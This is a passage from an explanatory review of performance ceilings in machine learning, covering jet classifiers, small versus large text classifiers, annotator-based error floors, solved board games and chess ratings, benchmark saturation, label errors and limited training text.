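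Physicists often reuse simulated jets many times because simulating new ones takes a lot of compute. Vigl and colleagues found that, with enough passes through a fixed set of jets, every model above a certain size reached about the same loss. That size grew roughly with the square root of the number of jets, so a hundred times as much data would raise it only about ninefold. Training on reused jets also took about ten times as much compute to reach a given loss as training on new ones.

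Batson and Kahn (2025), in *Scaling laws in jet classification*, also found that the apparent loss floor depended on the inputs. They trained small neural networks to recognise top jets from two numerical summaries of the same particles. The fitted floors were 0.19 for the first summary and 0.13 for the second. Making the networks three times as wide and three times as deep brought no gain, even with the largest training sets. The first summary gave the lower loss at every data size tested, up to 1.2 million jets, but the fits suggest that the second would overtake it with more data. A comparison at one data size can therefore favour the approach with the higher floor.

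A related task still benefits from scale. Researchers at ATLAS, a large experiment at the European physics laboratory CERN, trained classifiers to identify which type of quark started a jet. According to CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws*, they used up to 7.7 billion simulated jets, about 25 times as many as for the models in regular use. Performance improved steadily as the data and the models grew, with no sign of saturation. Vigl and colleagues report that the largest models had 3 billion parameters. They suggest that performance on their own task levelled off earlier partly because they used a faster, less detailed simulation.

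### Small and large models for sorting text

Companies and researchers often sort short texts by sentiment or topic. They can prompt a large language model to do it or fine-tune a much smaller one. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on labelled examples. It follows pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from broad data.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared small and large language models on four standard data sets. Two contain film reviews or phrases to classify as positive or negative, one contains news stories on four topics, and one contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The small models were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, whose standard versions have roughly 65 to 125 million parameters. The large models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were given instructions and, in some runs,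 a few examples. The small models scored about as well as the large ones, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and response time.

The small models also stopped improving early in training, usually reaching their best score on the validation data (examples set aside for checking progress) within a single pass through the training examples. For a model with 125 million parameters, one pass through the 25,000 long film reviews takes at most about 10^16 FLOPs, or about one fifty-billionth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Pre-training the small model takes far more compute, but developers only have to do it once and can then reuse the model for many tasks.

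In this comparison, only the small models were trained on the task's own labels, so size is not the only difference. A prompted model has to infer the conventions behind the labels, such as whether a mixed review counts as negative. The result therefore shows that labelled examples can make up for a large difference in size, but testing whether size still has an effect would require fine-tuning the large models on the same examples.

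A small model may need relatively few labelled examples to match a larger one. *Trained Miniatures* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which small fine-tuned models needed between 10 and 1,000 labelled examples on average to match larger general models, depending on the task. In another 2024 study, covering 16 data sets, small fine-tuned models did better than larger ones prompted with a few examples. The large models in these studies are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But on a task where the small model already makes almost as few errors as possible, a newer model can't be much more accurate.

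Rare categories are harder to classify. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a general model with 149 million parameters, to sort descriptions of terrorist attacks into nine types. It was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 79.3% for ConfliBERT, a model pre-trained on texts about armed conflict. ModernBERT was pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 600 times as many as the original BERT, but this general text did not make up for the lack of specialised text.

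On bombings, the two models were almost equal, with F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.95 and 0.96. Meher attributes the overall gap mainly to three rare types of attack, such as hijacking, which had only 613 training examples. But the gap amounts to about 1,460 of the 37,709 test incidents, and the three types have only 696 cases between them, so some of the difference must come from common attacks. Perhaps ModernBERT wrongly gave some of these rare labels. Its training counted each hijacking 278 times as heavily as usual, which encourages this mistake.

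A classifier can also use a large model for only the difficult cases. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa model sorted survey responses by topic and passed a response to GPT-3.5 when its own confidence was below 50%. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5%, at 4.4% of the cost of sending every response to GPT-3.5.

### Estimating the floor from annotators' disagreement

None of these text comparisons includes an estimate of the error floor, or Bayes error. If several people label each item, it can be estimated from their disagreement. With two possible labels, the Bayes error on an item is the probability of the less likely label. In 2023, Ishida and colleagues proposed estimating the Bayes error by averaging the minority's share of the labels over all items. Suppose ten people label each of three reviews, and their votes split 10–0, 9–1 and 7–3. The minority shares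 are 0%, 10% and 30%, so the estimate is 13.3%. With more than two possible labels, the average is taken over the share of votes that did not go to each item's most popular label.

The estimate is too low if there are few annotators per item. Suppose people are evenly divided about a review, so its true minority share is 50%. Ten annotators will often split 6–4 or 7–3 by chance, so their minority share averages only 38%. For three annotators the average is 25%, and for one it is always zero. The error is much smaller when most people agree. If 10% of people would choose the minority label, the average for ten annotators is almost exactly 10%.

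Careless annotators have the opposite effect. If each of them clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, even completely clear items will have a minority share of about 5%, and the estimated floor will be 5% when the true floor is zero.

Differences in information also distort the estimate. It was too high for the shrunken photographs described earlier, but it can also be too low. If annotators read a whole email but the classifier receives only the subject line, the annotators may agree perfectly about messages that no classifier could sort from the subject alone.

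Disagreement is also a poor guide when the label is a fact rather than a judgement. Ten people may all wrongly predict that a customer will return a product. Calibration can help. If customers returned the product in only 5% of the cases where 30% of annotators expected it, an analyst can replace the 30% with 5%. Ushio and colleagues recommend a form of calibration that keeps the items in the same order, but they show that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give the wrong floor. For example, annotators who can't tell two equally common classes apart might give every item a probability of 50%. That is correct on average, but it implies a floor of 50% even if a good model could separate the classes perfectly.

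*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) estimates reducible uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately on the same task or random variants of one model. If two models both give a review a 70% chance of being positive, their disagreement is zero and the uncertainty seems to lie in the review itself. If one gives 90% and the other 50%, the average is still 70%, but about a sixth of the uncertainty now comes from their disagreement.

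In most of their experiments, this disagreement shrank along a power law as the training data grew. But when Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a pre-trained language model, the measured uncertainty stayed flat as they added fine-tuning data. Disagreement is only a rough guide to how much improvement remains, because models with the same weakness can give the same wrong answer.

### Deciding whether to train a larger model

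Suppose a company sorts a million reviews a month as positive or negative, and its small model gets 5% of them wrong. It can find out in a few steps whether a larger model is worth training:

1. Estimate the most that any model could gain. The company asks ten people to label each of several hundred reviews, using only the text that the model receives. If their disagreement implies a floor of 4%, a perfect model would prevent at most 10,000 mistakes a month. If a larger model would cost $20,000 a month more to run, each prevented mistake would cost at least $2. The company can stop here if that is too much.

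2. Read a few hundred of the small model's mistakes. Some will turn out to be wrong test labels, which a larger model can't fix. Others may depend on facts that are missing from the input, such as the product's name. If most mistakes fall in a rare category, the cheapest improvement is usually to label more examples of it.

3. Train the small model on a quarter, a half and all of the data, then train a smaller and a larger version on all of it. If more data helps and more size doesn't, the company should collect data. If size helps, a larger model is worth testing further. If neither helps and the error is still well above the estimated floor, the inputs, the labels or the training method may be at fault.

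4. Adjust the training settings separately for each size. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, shows that the best settings for jet classifiers change predictably as the models grow. A larger model that uses the small model's settings may seem to have saturated when it has only trained badly.

5. Compare the models on the same test reviews and count only those where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose that, out of 10,000 reviews, only the larger model is right on 110 and only the smaller one on 60. The net gain is 50 reviews, or 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 0.26 points either way. A gain of 10 reviews would be well within the margin, so the company would need a larger test to tell whether it was real.

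6. Before training anything larger, try an existing large model on the reviews where the small model is least confident. If it corrects few of them, a larger model is unlikely to be worth the cost. If it corrects many, the company can send it only those reviews, and train its own larger model only if that would be cheaper at a million reviews a month.

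## What do games with known perfect play show?

For most tasks, researchers can only estimate the best possible score. Some board games are exceptions, because computers have worked out the best move in every position. In these games, researchers can see how far a trained program is from perfect play by matching it against a solver, a program that always finds the best move.

Researchers usually describe playing strength with Elo ratings, a system that comes from human chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match, where a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. A player rated d points above an opponent should average

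expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. A lead of 100 Elo predicts a score of 64%, 200 predicts 76%, 400 predicts 91% and 800 predicts 99%. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change nothing. In a solved game, researchers can set the perfect player's rating to zero and measure everyone else from there.

### Hex on seven board sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible. The board can be any size, and larger boards make the game harder. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

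The networks learned with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program starts with random moves and improves by playing against itself. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look several moves ahead. The network trains to predict who will win and to imitate the search, because the search finds better moves than the network alone.

Jones's networks ranged from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved about 2,800 versions from different stages of training and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. The strongest also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones set MoHex's rating to zero.

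Strength followed the same pattern on every board. Networks trained with very little compute played no better than random. The best rating then rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at zero. The best networks won about half of their games against MoHex, as a second perfect player would. Each of these matches had 128 games, enough to measure a network's distance from perfect play to within about 50 Elo.

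The approach to this ceiling looks very different from the shrinking gains of a falling error rate. Suppose a network starts 1,000 Elo below perfect play:

| Training compute | Elo rating | Score against the perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | −500 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% |

The second tenfold increase adds far more wins than the first, and the third adds none. Without a perfect opponent for comparison, it would be hard to tell from the ratings that progress was about to stop. The change may be less abrupt than this suggests, since Jones found that a smooth S-shaped curve fitted the data about equally well.

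Jones's fitted curves also show how the ceiling depends on the size of the board:

| Board | Training compute for perfect play (FLOPs) | Rating of random play |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.4 × 10^11 | −240 |
| 5×5 | 7 × 10^12 | −780 |
| 7×7 | 3.4 × 10^14 | −1,320 |
| 9×9 | 1.6 × 10^16 | −1,860 |

Each step in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven and widens the gap between random and perfect play. Jones says the gap grows by 500 Elo per step, but the paper's fitted curves give 270. The lower figure agrees better with the total gap of about 2,000 Elo that Jones reports for the 9×9 board, since the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 would add 3,000 Elo at the higher rate.

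A larger problem therefore has more room for improvement, and reaching the best possible performance takes more compute. The compute that gives perfect play on the 7×7 board leaves a network about 860 Elo below perfect play on the 9×9 board, where it would win less than 1% of its games against MoHex. Compute can also be used to search for better moves during play. On the 9×9 board, a network with ten times as much training could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search per move.

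Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones well. If the pattern continues, training a network to play perfectly on an 11×11 board would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs, far less than the 5 × 10^26 used in the largest known training run. But MoHex plays perfectly only up to 9×9, so Jones's method couldn't confirm that a network played perfectly on 11×11.

### Connect Four and Pentago

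Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, and Pentago, where they try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute and levelled off only near perfect play. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 Elo, less than half of Jones's figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the gain was smaller, but they suggest that the games themselves or the shape of the networks may explain it.

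The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo of a solver. The player who moves first in Connect Four can always win, so the solver wins every game it starts. If the players take turns starting, a network 10 Elo below the solver scores 48.6% overall, so it must score about 97% in the games it starts.

These networks were still poor at predicting the solver's output. When Neumann and Gros tested them on positions from random games, their move probabilities were far from the solver's, and their predictions of the winner hardly improved with size. One likely reason is that such positions seldom arise when both sides play well. In a later study that used positions from the programs' own games, larger networks predicted the winner more accurately. Search during play can also correct some of a network's mistakes, so a program's results can be close to the best possible while its network's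 loss is well above the lowest possible.

### Larger networks that played worse

That later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), also covered checkers and Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds. In both games, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so in that game at least, the ratings didn't fall because the networks had reached perfect play.

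Neumann and Gros trace the decline to how these games end. Players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty, so many games finish in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The larger Oware networks predicted the outcome of late positions better than the smaller ones but were worse at early positions, where accurate prediction matters most. The largest network improved on early positions at first, then got worse as training continued.

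The proposed explanation is that the value of a late position hardly changes during training, while the value of an early one changes as the program's play improves, so the network more easily forgets what it has learned about the opening. The evidence is weaker for checkers, where common late positions are harder to separate from the rest. Leaving late positions out of the training data does not solve the problem in Oware.

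Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared a Connect Four program's moves with a solver's in 60 games that the program played against itself. The program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in every game. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a victory. But in one game traced in detail, the position repeatedly changed between winning, drawn and losing. Neumann and Gros showed that AlphaZero can come very close to perfect play in Connect Four, but training can also produce a strong program that still falls short of that.

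Kong and colleagues also tested Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the poisoned corner loses. On a 10×11 grid, the standard program found a winning move less than half the time when one existed. When the team added the solver's moves to the training signal and left the self-play and search unchanged, the program played all 60 games perfectly. The standard program's weakness therefore came from its training, not from the game or the search budget. But even the improved program found a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly chosen positions. In Connect Four, the same change raised agreement with the solver to 84.9% but still produced no perfect games.

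### The rating of perfect chess

Nobody has solved chess, so programs can't be compared with a perfect player. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, has proposed a way to put an upper limit on ratings without solving the game. In his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he defines a "top-class" player as one that can expect to score at least 25% against any opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best chess programs already qualify.

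The limit follows from the Elo formula. If the program scores 25%, its opponent scores 75%, or three times as much, which corresponds to a lead of 400·log10 3, or about 191 Elo. When Regan made the argument, the leading program was Stockfish 17, an open-source chess engine rated in the 3600s, so no player could be rated above the 3800s. Regan treats 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

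The argument requires Stockfish to vary its moves slightly at random, because otherwise an opponent who knew the program could steer it into positions where it makes mistakes. Stockfish also needs plenty of time, and Regan assumes two hours per player plus 30 seconds per move. The most important assumption is the 25% figure, which is Regan's judgement and not a measurement.

Later versions have already gained part of the 191 Elo. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17 in the developers' tests, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more. Other tests give smaller gains. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a list of engine ratings, puts version 18 10 to 31 Elo above version 17, depending on the time allowed for each game.

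Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play by plotting players' ratings against the average size of their mistakes and extending the line to zero mistakes. One set of games gave 3193, which is lower than the ratings of today's engines, while a set of fast online games gave more than 4600. Another method, extending the line to 100% agreement with an engine's preferred moves, gave more than 5000. But strong engines agree with each other only about 75% of the time, so 100% is the wrong target. The engine Regan used in his analysis had a strength of about 3100 to 3200, and he warns that estimates above 3100 need other evidence.

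Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess ratings have a limit near 4000. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, believes that chess is a draw with perfect play and that a sufficiently strong player can always draw, against any opponent. This is a good reason to expect a ceiling if chess is a draw, but Friedel gives no calculation that puts it near 4000, and much of the article consists of ChatGPT's answers to his questions. One reader had estimated a limit of 3700 to 3800 by extrapolating from the rising share of draws between engines.

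These figures also depend on the rating list. According to the Stockfish developers, some lists had already rated version 15.1, from December 2022, above 4000. The Computer Chess Index rates the same version between 3488 and 3611. The lists use different opponents and conditions, so their ratings aren't comparable. The developers add that rating Stockfish on the human scale is almost impossible, because people so rarely win or draw against it.

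Even on a single list, perfect players could have different ratings. If chess is a draw, many opening moves probably preserve that draw. A perfect player that chose among them at random would never lose, but it would put so little pressure on weaker opponents that it might draw many games Stockfish would win. Another perfect player could choose the moves that cause its opponents the most trouble and earn a much higher rating.

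### How draws compress ratings

Games between top engines almost always end in draws if they start from a balanced position. Draws pull both players' scores towards 50%, which makes their ratings look closer. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, so its lead is only about 60 Elo. If we ignore the draws, it wins 19 of 21 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 390 Elo. If the same 19 wins and 2 losses came with 979 draws, the lead would be only 6 Elo.

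A small Elo lead can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability. If 90% of games are draws, a player that wins all the others leads by only 35 Elo. Engine testers get around this by starting from positions that favour one side and having the engines play each position twice, swapping sides. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 18 won four times as many of these pairs against version 17 as it lost, and Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many against version 18 as it lost.

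Draws can also make returns to compute seem to run out. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment that varied the compute Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016, used during play rather than training. When the engine examined a few thousand positions per move, doubling that number raised its rating by 335 Elo. At about 9 million positions per move, another doubling added only 14 Elo, although this figure comes from 100 games.

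At least part of this flattening comes from draws. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reports that the gain from each doubling shrinks much less if the calculation leaves draws out. Chess engines could also still improve beyond the level where the gains flattened. At the longest time limit in the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 is 356 Elo above Stockfish 8.

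A high draw rate also does not prove that the moves are nearly perfect. The 33rd world championship of correspondence chess, where players can use engines and have days for each move, had 126 draws and no wins, according to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*. A player can make many slightly inferior moves and still draw, as long as none of them turns the position into a loss. Two similar engines may also overlook the same winning chances.

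An engine's score against much weaker opponents stops changing long before its rating does. An engine 800 Elo stronger than a human champion should score 99%, and another 400 Elo would raise this only to 99.9%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that any cheap smartphone can now beat world champions. A larger computer may improve an engine's play, but it can hardly improve its results against people. They also note that in a game without draws whose perfect strategy is unknown, playing strength may have no upper limit, even though a win rate can't exceed 100%. These results don't show whether a narrow advantage is enough to win outside games.

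### Superhuman Go programs that still lose

Go programs have been far stronger than the best human players for years, but they still have exploitable weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that was trained to find weaknesses in a leading program and beat it with unusual play. One of the researchers later learned the technique and defeated several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended program.

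The same could be true of chess. Regan's limit holds only if Stockfish would score at least 25% against every possible opponent, including one trained to exploit it, but the existing evidence comes from ordinary opponents. If Stockfish 17 scored only 10% against some opponent, the largest possible lead over it would double to about 382 Elo, and the limit would rise to about 4000.

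## Is a flat curve proof of a ceiling?

Performance can stop rising well below the task ceiling. In chess, strong engines often draw against each other, which hides much of their progress. On other tasks, the test may have too few questions or too many errors in its answer key, or the model may have learned from too little data or the wrong kind. Researchers can test for each of these causes, because fixing the one responsible should make the curve rise again.

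### Too few questions

Even a test of 10,000 questions can be too small to detect an improvement. In the worked example with a 2% floor, the next tenfold increase in compute would reduce a model's 2.25% error rate by only 0.13 percentage points. On 10,000 questions, that error rate has a standard error of 0.15 points, so chance can easily hide the gain. If the models trained before and after the increase answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 105,000 questions for the gain to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

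As with the review classifiers, giving both models the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose both miss the same 2% of questions, the smaller model misses another 0.25%, and the larger one misses a different 0.125%. Then about 9,200 questions would be enough.

Before calling a curve flat, researchers can calculate the gain that the earlier trend predicts and check whether the test could detect a gain of that size. If the test could detect it and the score still doesn't change, the plateau is real, although something other than the task may be the cause.

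### The saturation index

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is based on the same idea. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is near 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to distinguish and near 0 when they are far apart. The 29 benchmarks described earlier as having a high or very high index all have values of at least 0.7.

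That count depends heavily on one choice. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the standard error uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. A test with 500 questions is therefore treated like one with about 22. The last column below repeats the calculation with the full number:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all questions counted |
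|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues tried this alternative too. The ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. Allowing for some extra noise is reasonable, since scores also vary with prompt wording and grading method.

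LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leading models score only about 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. The top five models on Math-500 all score above 98%. In mathematics, better models have repeatedly ended plateaus like LiveBench's.

The team also looked for design choices that keep a benchmark useful for longer. When they analysed all the properties together, a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula. The effect of age was modest. 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend on its own was not statistically significant.

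Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, although only four benchmarks did so. It also didn't matter whether models chose from a list or wrote their own answers. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age.

### High scores without the skill

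Even a score close to 100% doesn't prove that a model has mastered the skill. If only ten of 500 questions cover a rare type of problem, a model that fails half of those can still score 99%. Models may also have seen the questions before. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark items. They also cite evidence that some multiple-choice tests let models learn to pick the right option without reading the question.

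Two checks can reveal whether a score overstates a model's skill. One is to show the model only the answer options, without the question. If it still scores well above chance, the options contain clues to the answer. The other is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on them, its original score overstated its skill.

### Wrong labels and faulty grading

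If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that is always right will score only 95%. In 2020, Reiss and colleagues found that wrong labels in a standard test of recognising names in text were about as common as the best models' errors. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in widely used test sets, asked people to check them, and showed that the mistakes could change which model came first.

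Several of these early audits covered the full-size version of ImageNet. They found that between 11% and 22% of its test pictures had more than one valid label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, checked all 50,000 test pictures again and put the figure at 33%. They also found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8% of pictures that showed none of the 1,000 kinds of object. The corrections changed the order of the ten models they tested, as these five show:

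| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1st, unchanged |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3rd to 5th |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5th to 7th |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6th to 4th |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 8th, unchanged |

Part of the improvement comes from more lenient scoring, because the corrected test accepts any valid label when a picture shows several objects.

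EVA-02's score barely changed when the labels were corrected, but the original labels had hidden many of its errors. Among pictures that fit at least one category, 8.6% of the original labels were wrong, so a model that always named something in the picture could score at most 91.4%. The corrected labels show that EVA-02 still makes mistakes on 8.6% of the pictures, although its original score of 91.3% seemed to show that it had reached that limit. The published figures imply that it was marked correct for repeating the wrong label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled pictures. It presumably repeated them because its training labels contained similar mistakes.

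Wrong labels also contributed to a long plateau in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. For years, the best systems scored between 79% and 83% on the standard English test. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, started from a version of the test that others had already partly corrected. AI models flagged 363 of its 4,917 items as suspicious, and three lexicographers independently reviewed each one. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best language models now score about 95%.

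That rise reflects both better models and better labels. To isolate the effect of labels, Philippov and colleagues used AI models to relabel older systems' training text, then retrained three of those systems without changing their design. The systems' scores rose by several points, even on tests whose labels had not changed. Wrong labels had therefore impaired the systems' training as well as lowering their measured scores.

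The new plateau near 95% may partly reflect a real ceiling. The lexicographers often disagreed about the hardest items, which suggests that some of the dictionary's distinctions are too fine to judge from the sentence. When the team merged closely related meanings, the lexicographers agreed more often and the models became more accurate.

Some newer benchmarks contain even more mistakes. *OptiMind* (2025) reports errors in 50% of the test problems in IndustryOR and 41% of those in OptMATH, two benchmarks on turning business problems into mathematical ones. Experts spent a month cleaning the benchmarks used in the paper. They also found five faults in a version of IndustryOR that another team had already cleaned.

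The grading can also be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent failures on three physics benchmarks and blamed the model for only four. On two of the benchmarks, most of the faults were in rule-based automatic graders. Removing flawed questions and correcting the grading raised scores by 46 points on average, to between 85% and 95%. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79% and Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 76%, widening the gap between them from a quarter of a point to three points.

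Fixing errors in a benchmark can rearrange its whole leaderboard. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 AI systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries. Correcting a sample of questions from BIRD, a standard benchmark, moved the systems by an average of five places in the ranking, and some moved by nine. Shuffling 16 systems at random would move them by 5.3 places on average, so the original ranking was a poor guide to the corrected one.

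The most direct test for faulty labels is to score the same model on the original and corrected versions of a benchmark. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did this for a benchmark of office tasks. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one. Anyone who compared GPT-4's original score with a newer model's score on the corrected version would mistake those eight points for progress between the models.

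Correcting labels is slow, but comparing two models that tend to make different mistakes gives a quick first estimate of how many are wrong. Volkov and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and an image model called SigLIP2-g on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 newer pictures collected much as the original set was. The models agreed on 6,801 pictures, but the official label contradicted their shared answer on 11.2% of these. On the original pictures with corrected labels, their shared answer was wrong only 4.7% of the time. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, at least 436 of the newer pictures have wrong labels.

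Audits that check only disagreements between models and labels tend to raise scores, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the label keeps the point. A fairer audit also checks a random sample of the answers marked correct.

### A mismatch between training and task

A model can reach a plateau because its training did not prepare it for the task. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) combined results from more than 4,800 image models with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. The models had learned to classify either 303 million pictures from a collection called JFT or 14 million from a large version of ImageNet. Researchers had then tested them on other tasks, such as recognising car models or types of land in aerial photographs. In most tests, they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output,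 using 1 to 25 labelled pictures of each kind.

Abnar and colleagues compared the error on the new task with the error on the pre-training task and fitted this law:

new-task error = k·(pre-training error)^α + e

The constants k and α describe how strongly improvements in pre-training carry over to the new task. The constant e is the error that would remain on the new task even if the model made no mistakes in pre-training. Suppose k is 0.4, α is 2 and e is 10%. Halving the pre-training error from 50% to 25% would lower the new-task error from 20% to 12.5%, but reducing the pre-training error from 25% to zero would lower the new-task error only to 10%.

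On many tasks, accuracy levelled off well below 100%. The level of the plateau differed between the two pre-training collections and rose when the classifier received more labelled examples. Ambiguity in the pictures can't fully explain the plateaus, because it doesn't depend on the pre-training collection or the number of labelled examples. Larger models, more pre-training pictures and longer training all moved the results along the same curve, so increasing any of them further would have led to the same plateau.

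Accuracy levels off partly because the simple classifier receives only the network's output. If the network has discarded details that the new task needs, the classifier cannot reach as low an error rate as one given the whole image. Abnar and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the output of earlier layers. For microscope images of bowel tissue, where accuracy had levelled off early, a layer near the middle of the network worked better than the last one. The plateau also matters less when there are many labelled examples, because the choice of pre-training then has less effect.

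Later work found a similar mismatch in language models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the same pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. After the researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning on similar questions, both gaps shrank to half a point.

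Much of the older models' weakness on MMLU seems to have come from unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the older models did as well as the newer ones when the test measured which answer text the model assigned the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models were clearly ahead.

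Such a mismatch can also make a curve flat at the bottom. Some older models scored no better than chance before fine-tuning and improved by more than ten points after it. The fine-tuning used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, so this test takes very little compute compared with pre-training. If fine-tuning lifts a flat curve, a task ceiling was not the cause.

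### A fixed supply of text

If training text runs out, developers can still enlarge the model or train it on the same text repeatedly, but the gains eventually stop. This matters because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With standard settings, the loss on new text fell at first, then rose when they repeated the text too often or made the model too large. They then tried stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual strength, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. Finally,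 they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The estimated limits were:

| Method | Lowest loss with 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay, with an ever larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters each | 3.27 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 |

Standard training would need about five times as much text to match the last figure. The last three limits are extrapolations and have the same weaknesses as any fitted floor, but the improvement does not depend on them. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each already did as well as standard training would with 3.75 times as much text.

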